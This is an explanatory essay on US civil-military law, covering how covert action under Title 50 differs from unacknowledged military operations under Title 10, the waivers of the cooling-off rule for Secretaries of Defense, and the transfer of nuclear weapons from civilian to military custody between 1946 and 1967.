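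In covert action, the government hides its own role and may deny it if someone exposes the mission, whereas troops on a clandestine mission hide what they are doing. Soldiers often work clandestinely. Sometimes their government also does not intend to admit that they were there, which makes it hard to decide whether the mission falls under Title 10 or Title 50.

| | Covert action (Title 50) | Unacknowledged military operation (Title 10) |
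|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | Usually the CIA director, for the President | A military commander, under the Secretary of Defense |
| Who must approve it | The President, in a finding | The President or the Secretary, if open fighting has not begun; otherwise whoever the military's own orders require |
| Who in Congress hears of it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees, if a reporting law covers the mission |
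| When they hear | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards, for most lethal or capture missions outside war zones |
| May the government deny it? | Yes | Yes, if the mission counts as a "traditional military activity" |

### From Chile to Iran

The law that created the CIA in 1947 let it perform "such other functions and duties" as the National Security Council directed, and presidents took this as permission for covert action. For almost thirty years no statute required a president to personally approve such an operation. In 1974 the public learned that the Nixon administration had told the CIA to spend millions of dollars to keep Salvador Allende from winning Chile's presidency.

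Congress responded that year with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the President found the operation important to national security, and required timely notice to congressional committees. Almost any proposal could pass such a vague test, but Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, argues that the requirement worked by making it impossible for a president to claim afterwards that he had not known. Notice also allowed Congress to intervene, as it did when it heard about a covert programme in Angola and cut off the money.

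Hughes-Ryan covered only the CIA. In 1981 President Reagan extended the finding requirement to every agency, but he did so by executive order, which a president can change.

A few years later, Reagan's officials got around the system. They secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, and sent some of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to arm. The CIA helped with a shipment in November 1985 without a presidential finding. Reagan signed one the next month in an attempt to approve the CIA's help retroactively, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it.

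On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another Iran finding and kept it from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), CIA director William Casey reportedly agreed several months later to tell the Senate's intelligence committee before significant military equipment went to an ongoing operation for the first time. At the time, he was hiding an arms shipment to Iran from the committee. The senators learned about the missile sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

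### What the President must put in writing

Congress rewrote the rules on covert action in 1991, several of them in response to events in the Iran-Contra affair. They are now in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

- The President must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security.
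- He must do so in writing. If there is no time, someone must record his decision when he makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours.
- Apart from that emergency procedure, he may not approve an action, or any part of one, that has already taken place.
- He must name every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether he expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private company.
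- He may not authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

Section 3094 also bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until a finding exists. Neither section mentions international law, although most covert action breaks another country's law, and killing people on that country's territory may well violate its sovereignty.

The 48-hour rule covers paperwork within the executive branch. Congress argued for years over whether to require notice to its committees within 48 hours as well, but the 1991 Act sets no such deadline. The President must normally report a finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he may report it to only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the two parties' leaders in each chamber. He must give them written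 reasons for the restriction and, within 180 days, either show the finding to all members of both committees or state his reasons again. The other members must at least receive a general description of the finding.

A president may give no prior notice if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Congress used the word "timely" again even though Iran-Contra had shown how loosely lawyers could interpret it.

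The committees cannot veto an operation, because the U.S. Code states that these rules do not make their approval a condition for starting one. A senator who objects can complain to the President in private or try to cut the money in a later budget. Chesney points out that the eight leaders receive these briefings without their professional staff. This puts them in an even weaker position, since a party leader without a lawyer present may not know what to ask.

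### "Traditional military activities"

In 1991, Congress defined covert action as any US government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends its role not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Because this definition doesn't depend on which agency acts, it could cover military operations as well as those of intelligence agencies. The statute excludes several kinds of activity, including intelligence gathering and "traditional" military activities, a phrase it does not define.

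The meaning of "traditional military activity" comes from reports that congressional committees wrote to accompany the bill. In 1990 the Senate's intelligence committee proposed that an operation the government did not intend to acknowledge could not count as a traditional military activity. The Pentagon objected that this would bring deception, psychological operations and preparations for battle under the covert action rules. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill that year, mainly for other reasons, and the two sides kept negotiating as the Gulf War began.

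Under their compromise, an unacknowledged operation does not require a finding if military personnel command it and carry it out, and if it is connected with open hostilities that are under way or anticipated. If the hostilities are only anticipated, the President or the Secretary of Defense must have approved both the operation and planning for the hostilities.

The word "planning" made this exception very wide, because military staffs plan years ahead for wars that will probably never happen. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was labeling secret work "Operational Preparation of the Environment" when it had the "slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation.

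The Senate's intelligence committee had already tried to narrow the exception in 2003. Under its proposal, an unacknowledged mission would have needed a finding unless American forces were openly present in the same country. The Pentagon and the armed services committees resisted, and the committees would have lost influence to the intelligence committees. An official insisted that an agent who enters Iran to prepare a hostage rescue is doing military work. The example supports the Pentagon's case, since nobody could have prepared the 1980 rescue attempt with an open American presence in Tehran.

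Where no finding was required, the military wrote its own approval rules. Chesney, relying on press accounts, describes an order from 2003 or 2004 that let special operations forces pursue al-Qaeda in at least 15 countries. In Iraq and Afghanistan they could kill without higher approval. In Somalia they needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, and in Pakistan or Syria from the President. Robert Gates later tightened the system so that the President approved lethal missions in advance, at least by type. This resembled the finding requirement, but a later secretary could undo it with a new order.

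### The bin Laden raid under each title

Under Title 50, Obama needed a finding that covered the bin Laden raid and named the Defense Department as a participant. His order went to CIA Director Leon Panetta and then to Vice Admiral William McRaven, who headed Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for units such as SEAL Team Six. The President had to notify the intelligence committees or eight congressional leaders. If the SEALs had returned unnoticed without finding bin Laden, the United States could have said nothing or denied that they had entered Pakistan.

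Under Title 10, the order would have gone through Gates as Secretary of Defense. McRaven's troops would have been under military command, which meets the first condition for a traditional military activity. Whether the raid met the second is less certain, because the United States was openly at war in Afghanistan but did not admit to fighting in Pakistan, and lawyers disagreed about whether a war against al-Qaeda extended there. Still, Obama approved the raid himself, so his lawyers could have used the alternative for anticipated hostilities, in which case he would have needed no finding. In 2011 no statute clearly required anyone to tell the armed services committees about an individual mission of this kind.

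So the choice of Title 50 brought more formal oversight in this case. Officials may have had other reasons for choosing it. Press reports at the time suggested that the military needed a host country's consent to use force but the CIA did not. Chesney finds no basis for the idea that covert action is exempt from the laws of war, but he considers the question of another country's sovereignty harder. He also suspects that practical motives mattered a great deal. Pakistan's leaders might have found a CIA operation easier to explain than an American military one, and after ten years of looking for bin Laden, the CIA could reasonably want a share of the credit.

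*Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (Wall, 2011) recounts Panetta's awkward description of the command, in which the President had commanded through him but "the real commander" was McRaven. If McRaven really commanded the raid, it looks much like an ordinary military operation. Obama also announced it publicly within hours. If he had always planned to announce a success, the mission was meant to be deniable only if it failed.

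Military forces worked under CIA authority in other operations too. In September 2011, military and CIA drones under the CIA's authority killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda figure in Yemen. Air Force crews were also flying the drones that the CIA commanded over Pakistan.

### What the military must report

Congress has since written more reporting duties into Title 10. Three sections matter most for secret work.

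Section 127e lets the Secretary of Defense spend up to $100 million a year supporting foreign forces, militias or individuals who help American special operations troops fight terrorists. The money might be used to train and equip a local unit that raids a terrorist camp with American advisers nearby. The US ambassador has to agree. The Secretary normally has to tell the armed services and appropriations committees 15 days before starting such support, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The section does not authorize covert action.

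Section 130f, enacted in 2013, requires the Secretary to notify the same committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation. These operations include lethal and capture missions by American forces outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict. A military version of the bin Laden raid would probably fall under the section today. In 2012, Chesney had proposed a similar duty to inform the armed services committees.

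Section 394 covers military cyber operations, which can be hard to classify as espionage or sabotage because the same hidden program in a foreign power station can copy data one year and switch off the turbines the next. Congress settled much of this question in 2018 by declaring that a clandestine military cyber operation counts as a traditional military activity, so it needs no finding. The Secretary briefs the defence committees on these operations every quarter, and section 395 requires written notice of the most sensitive ones within 48 hours.

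These rules leave a gap for troops who rent safe houses or survey landing sites for a possible war. Section 130f doesn't apply to them because they haven't killed or captured anyone. If they are also collecting intelligence, the Pentagon should still tell the intelligence committees, because the military exception exempts them only from the covert action rules. In 2009 the House intelligence committee believed the Pentagon was not always doing so.

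### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By 30 November 2026 it had disclosed 73 strikes and killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Southern Command, the combatant command for most of Latin America, announces the strikes and usually posts a video. It calls the dead "narco-terrorists" but seldom gives their names or evidence of drugs.

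Because the government publicly acknowledges the strikes, they are not covert action and need no presidential finding. President Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that a classified legal opinion treats members of at least two dozen groups on a secret list as enemy combatants, whom the government thinks it may kill.

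The administration reported the first strike on a suspected drug boat to Congress under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. Many Democrats and legal experts argued that Congress had authorised no war and that the strikes were killings of civilians. They objected most strongly to the attack of 2 September 2025, in which the military killed two survivors with a follow-up strike. The administration and many Republicans defended the attack as lawful. For decades the Coast Guard had stopped such boats and arrested the crews, and it still does so in the eastern Pacific.

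Congress has mostly let the campaign continue, and Democrats' attempts to restrict it failed. But in December 2025, Congress held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees the unedited videos of the strikes and the orders behind them.

Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul called the attacks unlawful and possibly crimes against humanity. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued the US government for wrongful death. In November 2026 a group of Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first suit by survivors. They allege that two drones from an American vessel hit their boat hours after Ecuador's navy had searched it and found no contraband.

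### Venezuela

Trump used both Title 10 and Title 50 authorities against Venezuela and talked openly about each. In October 2025 he confirmed that he had authorised the CIA to act inside the country. CBS News' *Alleged drug smugglers jumped overboard in latest boat strikes, U.S. military says* recounts that in December he told reporters the United States had "knocked out" a "big facility" where boats loaded drugs, while his administration gave few details. CNN attributed the attack to a CIA drone. If that is correct, the attack probably needed a presidential finding, and Trump gave up deniability, the one advantage that covert action has over an open military strike.

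On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Venezuela and took them to the United States to face drug charges. The administration described the raid as an arrest with military support. It did not consider the Posse Comitatus Act an obstacle, because the Justice Department has maintained since 1989 that the Act does not apply abroad.

The department's Office of Legal Counsel had approved the plan in a 22-page opinion dated 23 December. Its lawyers concluded that the President could order the raid as Commander in Chief, and that an operation of this size and length would not be a war requiring Congress's consent. According to The Independent's *US releases legal memo citing justifications for Maduro’s capture*, they assumed that up to 200 guards might protect Maduro and thought this justified sending soldiers along. They did not decide whether the raid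 would violate international law. *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn’t constrained by US or international law* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026) reported that the office relied heavily on a 1989 opinion in which William Barr claimed that a president may order arrests abroad even if they violate international law.

Even Republican leaders in Congress said they had no advance notice. Section 130f did not entitle them to any, because the Secretary reports such missions after they happen. The covert action rules would normally have required Trump to tell at least the eight leaders first, or explain later why he had not. Senate Republicans, under pressure from Trump, then voted to dismiss a resolution that would have limited further attacks.

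Maduro has asked the court to dismiss his case because he was a head of state. *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro's Immunity Arguments* (Dodge, 2026) expects him to have difficulty with that claim. In June 2026 the US military killed the leader of the gang Tren de Aragua inside Venezuela. *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela* (Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the killing amounted to murder.

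### Escape, or a different committee?

Wall, a former legal adviser to special operations forces in the Middle East, thinks the Title 10–Title 50 debate is misnamed. The Secretary of Defense has powers under both titles, so using one doesn't exclude the other. Wall argues that troops acting under a military commander on the Secretary's order are conducting a military operation, even when an observer could not tell it from the CIA's work. He thinks the dispute is really about which congressional committee supervises, and that Congress could end it by modernising its committees.

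Much of Wall's argument is persuasive. The armed services committees fund the Pentagon's programmes and know them well, and their members can be as demanding as those on the intelligence committees. Chesney, who worries much more than Wall about gaps in oversight, also wanted to send the missing reports to the armed services committees. But Wall's answer works only if some committee has a right to be told, and for many unacknowledged missions in 2011, no committee clearly had that right.

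Section 130f has since closed part of that gap. Reassigning oversight to another committee would not remove the remaining differences. A finding requires the President's personal approval, usually before anyone acts, while Title 10 often lets the Secretary approve a mission and report it afterward. A president who wants to act without telling Congress first therefore has good reason to use Title 10, as the Maduro raid showed. The President could also have delayed notice under Title 50, but he would have had to give the intelligence committees his reasons.

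The boat strikes are a poor example of the executive branch avoiding congressional oversight by choosing between Title 10 and Title 50. Congress knew about the strikes within days, and the majority voted not to stop them, as it would have under either title.

Chesney's main proposal would make the label matter less. He would require the President, or at least the Secretary of Defense, to approve any lethal mission in a country where American troops are not already fighting openly, whichever agency carries it out. He would also let the committees' senior lawyers attend the briefings for the eight leaders, so that someone present would know what the law required. Neither change would give Congress a veto.

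## Retired officers as Secretary of Defense: the cooling-off rule

Federal law requires the President to appoint the Secretary of Defense, who is second in the operational chain of command, "from civilian life". Under a cooling-off rule, a former regular officer must also wait seven or ten years before taking the job.

If a general were Secretary of Defense, the chain of command below the President would consist entirely of soldiers. McInnis (2021) told senators in *Civilian Control of the Armed Forces* that the Secretary also settles budget disputes between the services and answers to Congress for the department. A career in one service is poor preparation for judging between them.

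The requirement that a secretary be appointed "from civilian life" would achieve little by itself, because a general becomes a civilian on the day he retires. The waiting period gives him time to loosen his ties to the officers he served with. It may also help keep serving officers out of partisan politics. The defence analyst Kathleen Hicks warned senators in 2017 that if presidents routinely chose recently retired officers, serving officers would have a reason to speak as partisans, and politicians would start asking about their views.

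### Ten years, seven years, and ten again for generals

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense*, is section 113(a) of Title 10. It makes the wait depend on rank:

- A regular officer below grade O-7 must wait seven years after leaving active duty.
- A regular officer at O-7 or above must wait ten years. O-7 is the lowest grade of general or admiral.

Officials have also called the post "Secretary of War" since September 2025, but Congress had not made that title law by June 2026, according to Military Times' *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (2026).

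The National Security Act of 1947 put all the armed services under a new Secretary of Defense. The House wanted to bar anyone who had ever held a regular commission, while the Senate bill required only that the Secretary be a civilian. Negotiators settled on a ten-year cooling-off period and left no record of their reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) infers from the debates that members wanted to stop one service from dominating the new department and to protect civilian control while the country kept a large peacetime force. It also suggests that they were wary of the wartime commanders, whose fame few civilian politicians could match, and thought that fame would fade within ten years.

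In 2007 Representative Walter Jones called the rule outdated and proposed cutting the wait from ten years to three. The House's defence bill set the wait at five years, the Senate's bill kept it at ten, and the final act, for fiscal year 2008, set it at seven. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* (2011) therefore has a single seven-year rule for every rank.

Congress restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals in 2021, after waiving the cooling-off rule twice in four years. It also tightened the corresponding rule for the service secretaries. Elaine Luria, a former congresswoman and Navy veteran, linked the changes to those two waivers in a post quoted in Military Times' *Cao needs special waiver from Congress to become Navy secretary* (2026).

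### Whom the rule misses

The rule covers only officers "of a regular component". Former enlisted soldiers can therefore become Secretary without waiting, as can Reserve and National Guard officers, even those who have fought abroad on Title 10 duty.

Pete Hegseth served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army National Guard officer and became Secretary in January 2025, a few years after leaving the Guard. He needed no waiver. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. A waiver is an ordinary bill, which a minority of senators can block unless 60 vote to advance it, so a regular officer who needed one and had Hegseth's level of support would almost certainly have failed.

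One can reasonably argue for treating the two groups differently. Most Guard and reserve officers spend their working lives among civilians, whereas the historian Eliot Cohen told senators in 2017 that a military career is life in a "total institution", comparable in some ways to the priesthood. But the exemption depends on the type of commission, not on how an officer spent his time, so it also covers a Guard officer with many years of full-time duty.

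The law sets no other test of fitness for a Secretary of Defense. Maurer (2025) points out in *Reckless Shameless and Blameless* that it requires no particular experience, knowledge or judgment, and that a private must meet more professional requirements to finish basic training. Congress has in effect restricted the appointment of recently retired officers, who have relevant experience, while leaving the job open to people who have none.

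### Marshall, Mattis and Austin

Congress has waived the rule for three Secretaries.

| | George Marshall, 1950 | James Mattis, 2017 | Lloyd Austin, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required wait | Ten years | Seven years | Seven years |
| How far short he fell | The full ten years, because he was legally on active duty; about six and a half, counted from his retirement in 1947 | Almost three and a half years | A little over two years |
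| House vote on the waiver | 220–105 | 268–151 | 326–78 |
| Senate vote on the waiver | 47–21 | 81–17 | 69–27 |
| Senate vote to confirm him | 57–11 | 98–1 | 93–2 |

President Truman had lost patience with his Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, and in September 1950, with the Korean War going badly, he chose George Marshall to replace him. Marshall had led the Army through the Second World War and had then been Secretary of State, a post with no waiting period. He had retired from the Army in 1947 but returned to the active list in 1949, as the law allowed for five-star generals, with almost no duties. Congress therefore had to suspend both the cooling-off rule and a ban on active Army officers holding civil office for him.

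The Senate Armed Services Committee considered two ways to let Marshall serve. One was to add "except in time of war" to the rule, which would have opened the post to any general in any later war. The committee instead chose a law that applied only to Marshall. Its chairman, Millard Tydings, explained that this would leave the rule intact, and anyone else it barred would need another special act.

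Senator William Knowland thought this protection was worth little. He called the bill "the old story of the camel getting his head in under the tent" and predicted that any president would find a second waiver easier to get. He also complained that Truman had given the committee a day's notice to change a fundamental law. Congress passed the bill within the week, with a nonbinding clause saying that it should approve no more military men for the post after Marshall.

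Marshall himself agreed with the principle. He told the senators that as a young lieutenant he had thought the Army would get nowhere until a soldier was Secretary of War, but that after more years of service he had come to the "fixed conclusion" that a soldier should never hold the post.

The 2017 waiver was also written for one person, the retired Marine general Mattis. It did not name him, but it covered only the first Secretary appointed after it took effect. Few people feared that Mattis would defy the President, and the Congressional Research Service describes a debate mostly about habits and appearances. Cohen asked whether a recent general would favour his own service, or side with the Joint Chiefs against the department's civilian staff. Senator David Perdue answered that cyberwarfare and a nuclear North Korea made the moment unique and that Mattis had an unusual combination of skills.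 Senator John McCain noted that twelve presidents had been generals.

Four years later President Biden chose Austin, a retired Army general who would be the first Black Secretary of Defense. His supporters thought this mattered in a force where, in June 2020, two of the 41 four-star officers were Black. Senator Tom Cotton now called his vote for Mattis's waiver a mistake. He worried that another waiver would lead the public to believe that exceptions were routine and that only officers knew enough to run the Pentagon (Dickstein, *Austin waiver, confirmation sent to Senate floor; House to vote on waiver*, 2021). Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Army veteran, opposed the waiver but promised to judge Austin on his merits if it passed. Both houses approved the waiver on 21 January 2021, the day after Biden took office (USNI News, *Congress Approves Waiver for Lloyd Austin to Serve as SECDEF*, 2021).

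Duckworth had treated Mattis the same way, and the vote totals suggest that many other senators did too. Seventeen senators voted against Mattis's waiver, but only one voted against his confirmation. For Austin, 27 voted against the waiver and two against confirmation. The separate waiver vote let these senators object to appointing recently retired officers without opposing a nominee they thought was qualified.

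### Did the critics turn out to be right?

Marshall's year in office offers little support for the fear that a general would protect other generals. In April 1951 Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, one of the most celebrated American commanders still in uniform, for publicly opposing his policy in Korea. Marshall supported the decision and defended it before Congress, which a Secretary without his standing might have found harder to do.

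Mattis's critics had predicted that he would lean on people in uniform, and several scholars and former officials later concluded that he had. They said he gave the Joint Staff policy work that belonged to his civilian officials. In 2018 a bipartisan commission created by Congress reported that civilian voices in the Pentagon were "relatively muted" on central questions of strategy. It was especially worried that decisions about where to send forces, and which ones, were shifting toward the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Chairman during Mattis's tenure was Joseph Dunford, another Marine, who had commanded a regiment under Mattis in Iraq.

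Much of this decline had other causes. Budget cuts after 2011 had led to hiring freezes and reduced the civilian staff. Congress had expanded the Chairman's role in 2016. The Trump administration left posts empty or filled them with acting officials, and the decline continued after Mattis left. One former official quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought civilian oversight had been weakening under President Obama and then "fell off a cliff". Mattis's defenders add that he ran the department well through serious crises, including North Korea's long-range missile tests in 2017.

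Mattis probably made an existing problem worse. Any Secretary would have inherited the same depleted offices, but Mattis had some choice about where to send the work. It is unclear whether three and a half more years of retirement would have changed his habits.

Another, subtler problem was that many Americans could not tell whether Mattis had retired or was still a serving general, according to a study cited by McInnis. President Trump often referred to him by his rank, which probably added to the confusion.

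Austin's record is harder to interpret. His deputy was Hicks, the civilian expert who had warned against making such appointments routine. When Biden overruled generals who wanted to keep about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan, Austin carried out the withdrawal. His worst lapse came in January 2024, when he was in hospital for three days before the White House learned of it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs found out two days before the President's staff did, which is odd in a system built on civilian control. But civilians also hide illnesses, so the lapse may not reflect Austin's military background.

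### A rule that Congress has always waived

Congress has granted the waiver each time a president has asked for one for a Secretary of Defense: George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. Senator William Knowland had warned that the first waiver would lead to others. Congress declared in 1950 that Marshall should be the last military officer appointed to the post, but it granted both later waivers anyway.

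Promises by individual members have lasted little better. According to Dickstein, Senator Jack Reed called Mattis's waiver a "once-in-a-generation" exception in 2017 and said he would not support another. He then supported Austin's. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick for Navy secretary is likely to face Iran war questions* (2026) reports that he used much the same phrase about Austin in 2021.

It is unclear who could enforce the rule if the Senate confirmed an ineligible nominee without a waiver. The Congressional Research Service could not say what the legal consequences would be, and some lawyers think Congress has no power to limit the President's choice in this way.

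One defense of the cooling-off rule is that Congress made it waivable, and that most of its effect comes from the waiver vote. An ordinary nomination needs a simple majority of the Senate and does not go to the House. A waiver must pass the House as well, and a minority of senators has a chance to block it. It also forces a public debate about civilian control, in which the nominee has to explain how he would protect it. Austin met privately with House members to ease their concerns, which a nominee for another cabinet post would have had little reason to do.

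Congress has granted all three waivers that presidents have requested, but this does not prove that the rule has no effect, since nobody can count the generals whom presidents decided not to nominate because of it. No president requested a waiver between 1950 and 2017. All three nominees also had wide support, as their confirmation votes show. The rule would matter most for a nominee whom barely half the Senate supported, and Congress has never had to decide on a waiver for one.

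The reply gets weaker if waivers become frequent, because members will then treat the vote as a formality. The record from 2021 is mildly encouraging. Senate votes against a waiver rose from 17 for Mattis to 27 for Austin, although opposition fell in the House, and Congress lengthened the wait for generals later that year. Under the present rule, Mattis would have been ineligible until 2023 and Austin until 2026.

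### Hung Cao and the Navy

A case under the matching seven-year rule for service secretaries has now reached Congress. On 1 September 2026 President Trump announced that he would nominate Hung Cao as Secretary of the Navy. Cao left the Navy as a captain in October 2021, so he is about two years short. *Ông Hùng Cao còn chờ điều kiện gì*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended him on 1 December but that he still needed a waiver from both Houses.

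Cao lacks the broad support that Mattis and Austin had. At his hearing in November, Democrats attacked his record on sailors' mental health and asked whether he would protect officers from political interference in their careers. Their votes matter because Republicans do not have 60 senators, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Cotton, a Republican, told Defense News in 2021 that he could not imagine supporting another waiver for a Secretary of Defense, though he may see a service secretary differently.

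The argument for the rule is somewhat weaker for service secretaries. They are outside the operational chain of command, and the Secretary of the Navy isn't expected to be neutral between the Navy and the Army. But he does supervise admirals, and many of those now under Cao outranked him five years ago.

Cao's case has also exposed a gap in the rule, which restricts appointments but does not stop someone from doing the job temporarily. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025 as under secretary, the Navy's second civilian post, which has no waiting period. He became acting secretary when the previous secretary left in April 2026 and has run the department since. Without a waiver from Congress, he will become eligible in October 2028, three months before Trump's term ends.

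## Nuclear weapons: civilian custody and military use

Congress wrote the cooling-off rule to keep recent officers out of one civilian job. A year earlier, it had gone much further by transferring the atomic bomb from the Army to a civilian agency. In a war, military airmen would drop the bomb, but they would not have one until the President ordered the agency to hand it over.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

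The Army built the first bombs through the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. One early bill would have let serving officers help run the project's successor agency. Senator Brien McMahon proposed full civilian control instead. His supporters feared that officers would start an unthinking arms race and make life unpleasant for the scientists. Groves objected to civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but President Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

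In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave each side a different part of the work:

- The Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, developed, made and kept the weapons. It also owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium.
- The President had to approve weapons production at least once a year. He could also order the commission to hand weapons over to the services for whatever use he thought national defence required.
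- The services had a liaison committee, which the commission had to consult on military matters. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could appeal to the President.

A single presidential order was therefore enough to move a bomb from civilian to military custody. The President did not need a vote in Congress or an emergency, and he did not have to set a date for the bomb's return.

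The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 doesn't specify who may order a nuclear attack, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to do so, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman had already told the military in August 1945 that it needed his permission for any further atomic bombing, after he learned how many civilians had died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Establishes Sole Presidential Authority* (2023).

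### The military asks, and Truman refuses

At first the division caused almost no delay. In April 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. None were assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. The figure comes from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Pentagon's own account of the dispute, which was written by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) and was originally secret.

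That November the chairman of the liaison committee told Lilienthal that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. The military also argued that, even with instant access, it could not rely on weapons it had no experience handling, storing or maintaining. Lilienthal was unimpressed, although the military lacked that experience largely because the commission had the bombs. An officer needed a clearance involving a full FBI investigation even to look at an empty bomb casing.

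General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, set out the services' case in the spring of 1948. He argued that the chain of command should run straight from the President to combat units and had to include control of their weapons. If a job had "two masters", somebody might fail to act because he was confused about whose job it was. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had already made the opposite case at a meeting in May, arguing that the bombs were complex and that the people who inspected them should be able to see how to improve them.

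In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July Secretary of Defense James Forrestal brought the service secretaries to the White House to ask for custody of the bombs. Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records Lilienthal's answer that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have wide diplomatic consequences. In Lilienthal's own notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), the Secretary of the Army complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal doubted that this reassured the President.

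Truman told the meeting that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. He then refused the request. In his formal reply, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. He had also told Forrestal that he might reconsider the question after the autumn elections.

Truman's remark combined two separable powers, custody of the bombs and authority to order their use. He could have let the Air Force hold the bombs and still kept the sole right to order their use, which is roughly the arrangement today. Civilian custody added a physical barrier, because an officer who wanted to launch a nuclear attack without an order did not have the bombs.

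By 1950 the separation between civilian custody and military use was already weak. At one storage site, known as Baker, the Atomic Energy Commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500, including some 200 guards. Military technicians inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision, and the commission had too few staff to manage without them.

### How custody moved

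In early bombs, the nuclear material sat in a removable capsule, separate from the casing, explosives and electronics. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready for fast aircraft to carry them overseas.

On 6 April 1951 Truman called in Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, and told him that a small number of nuclear capsules would go to the Air Force. Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea, and Truman feared that they would drive the Americans out, according to the US Department of Energy. Dean learned of the decision only after Truman had made it, but he left with the impression that the President would at least consult the commission before using the bombs. They reached Guam in late June.

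| When | What the military received | Approximate total stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| June 1951 | A few complete bombs, on Guam | 440 |
| June 1953 | Capsules to match the non-nuclear parts it held on ships and in places under full US control | 1,160 |
| August 1955 | Weapons of up to 600 kilotons for bases at home and abroad | 2,280 |
| February 1959 | Larger weapons at those bases | 12,300 |
| February 1967 | The remaining reserve | 31,900 (projected) |

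In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule giving the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. This set no real limit on the number inside the country, because the military could always show that having more weapons nearby would make it readier.

The next year, in the US Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting Secretary of Defense asked for custody of every completed weapon. The department now argued that atomic weapons were "not basically" different from others, a claim Lilienthal had disputed in 1948. The State Department agreed to the transfer, as the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953) shows, but President Eisenhower at first approved the transfer of only the matching capsules.

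In 1955 Eisenhower tried to preserve the division between civilian custody and military use for the largest weapons. Any weapon above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the Atomic Energy Commission's custody even on a military base. The commission posted custodians at these bases, and nobody could put a capsule into one of these bombs unless a custodian agreed and was present.

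The arrangement lasted less than four years. Custodians had to travel with the capsules, which delayed shipments. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in authorising the emergency transfer of weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure that required custodians to hand over every finished weapon once a senior commander declared a defence emergency, without waiting for a specific decision by the President.

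From February 1957 the commission used military officers as its custodians at these bases, so one officer in effect held the weapons for civilians until another officer needed them. Eisenhower ended even this separation in 1959. President Johnson transferred the commission's remaining custody to the military in 1967, when, according to the Pentagon's history, the time for operational decisions had fallen "from hours to minutes".

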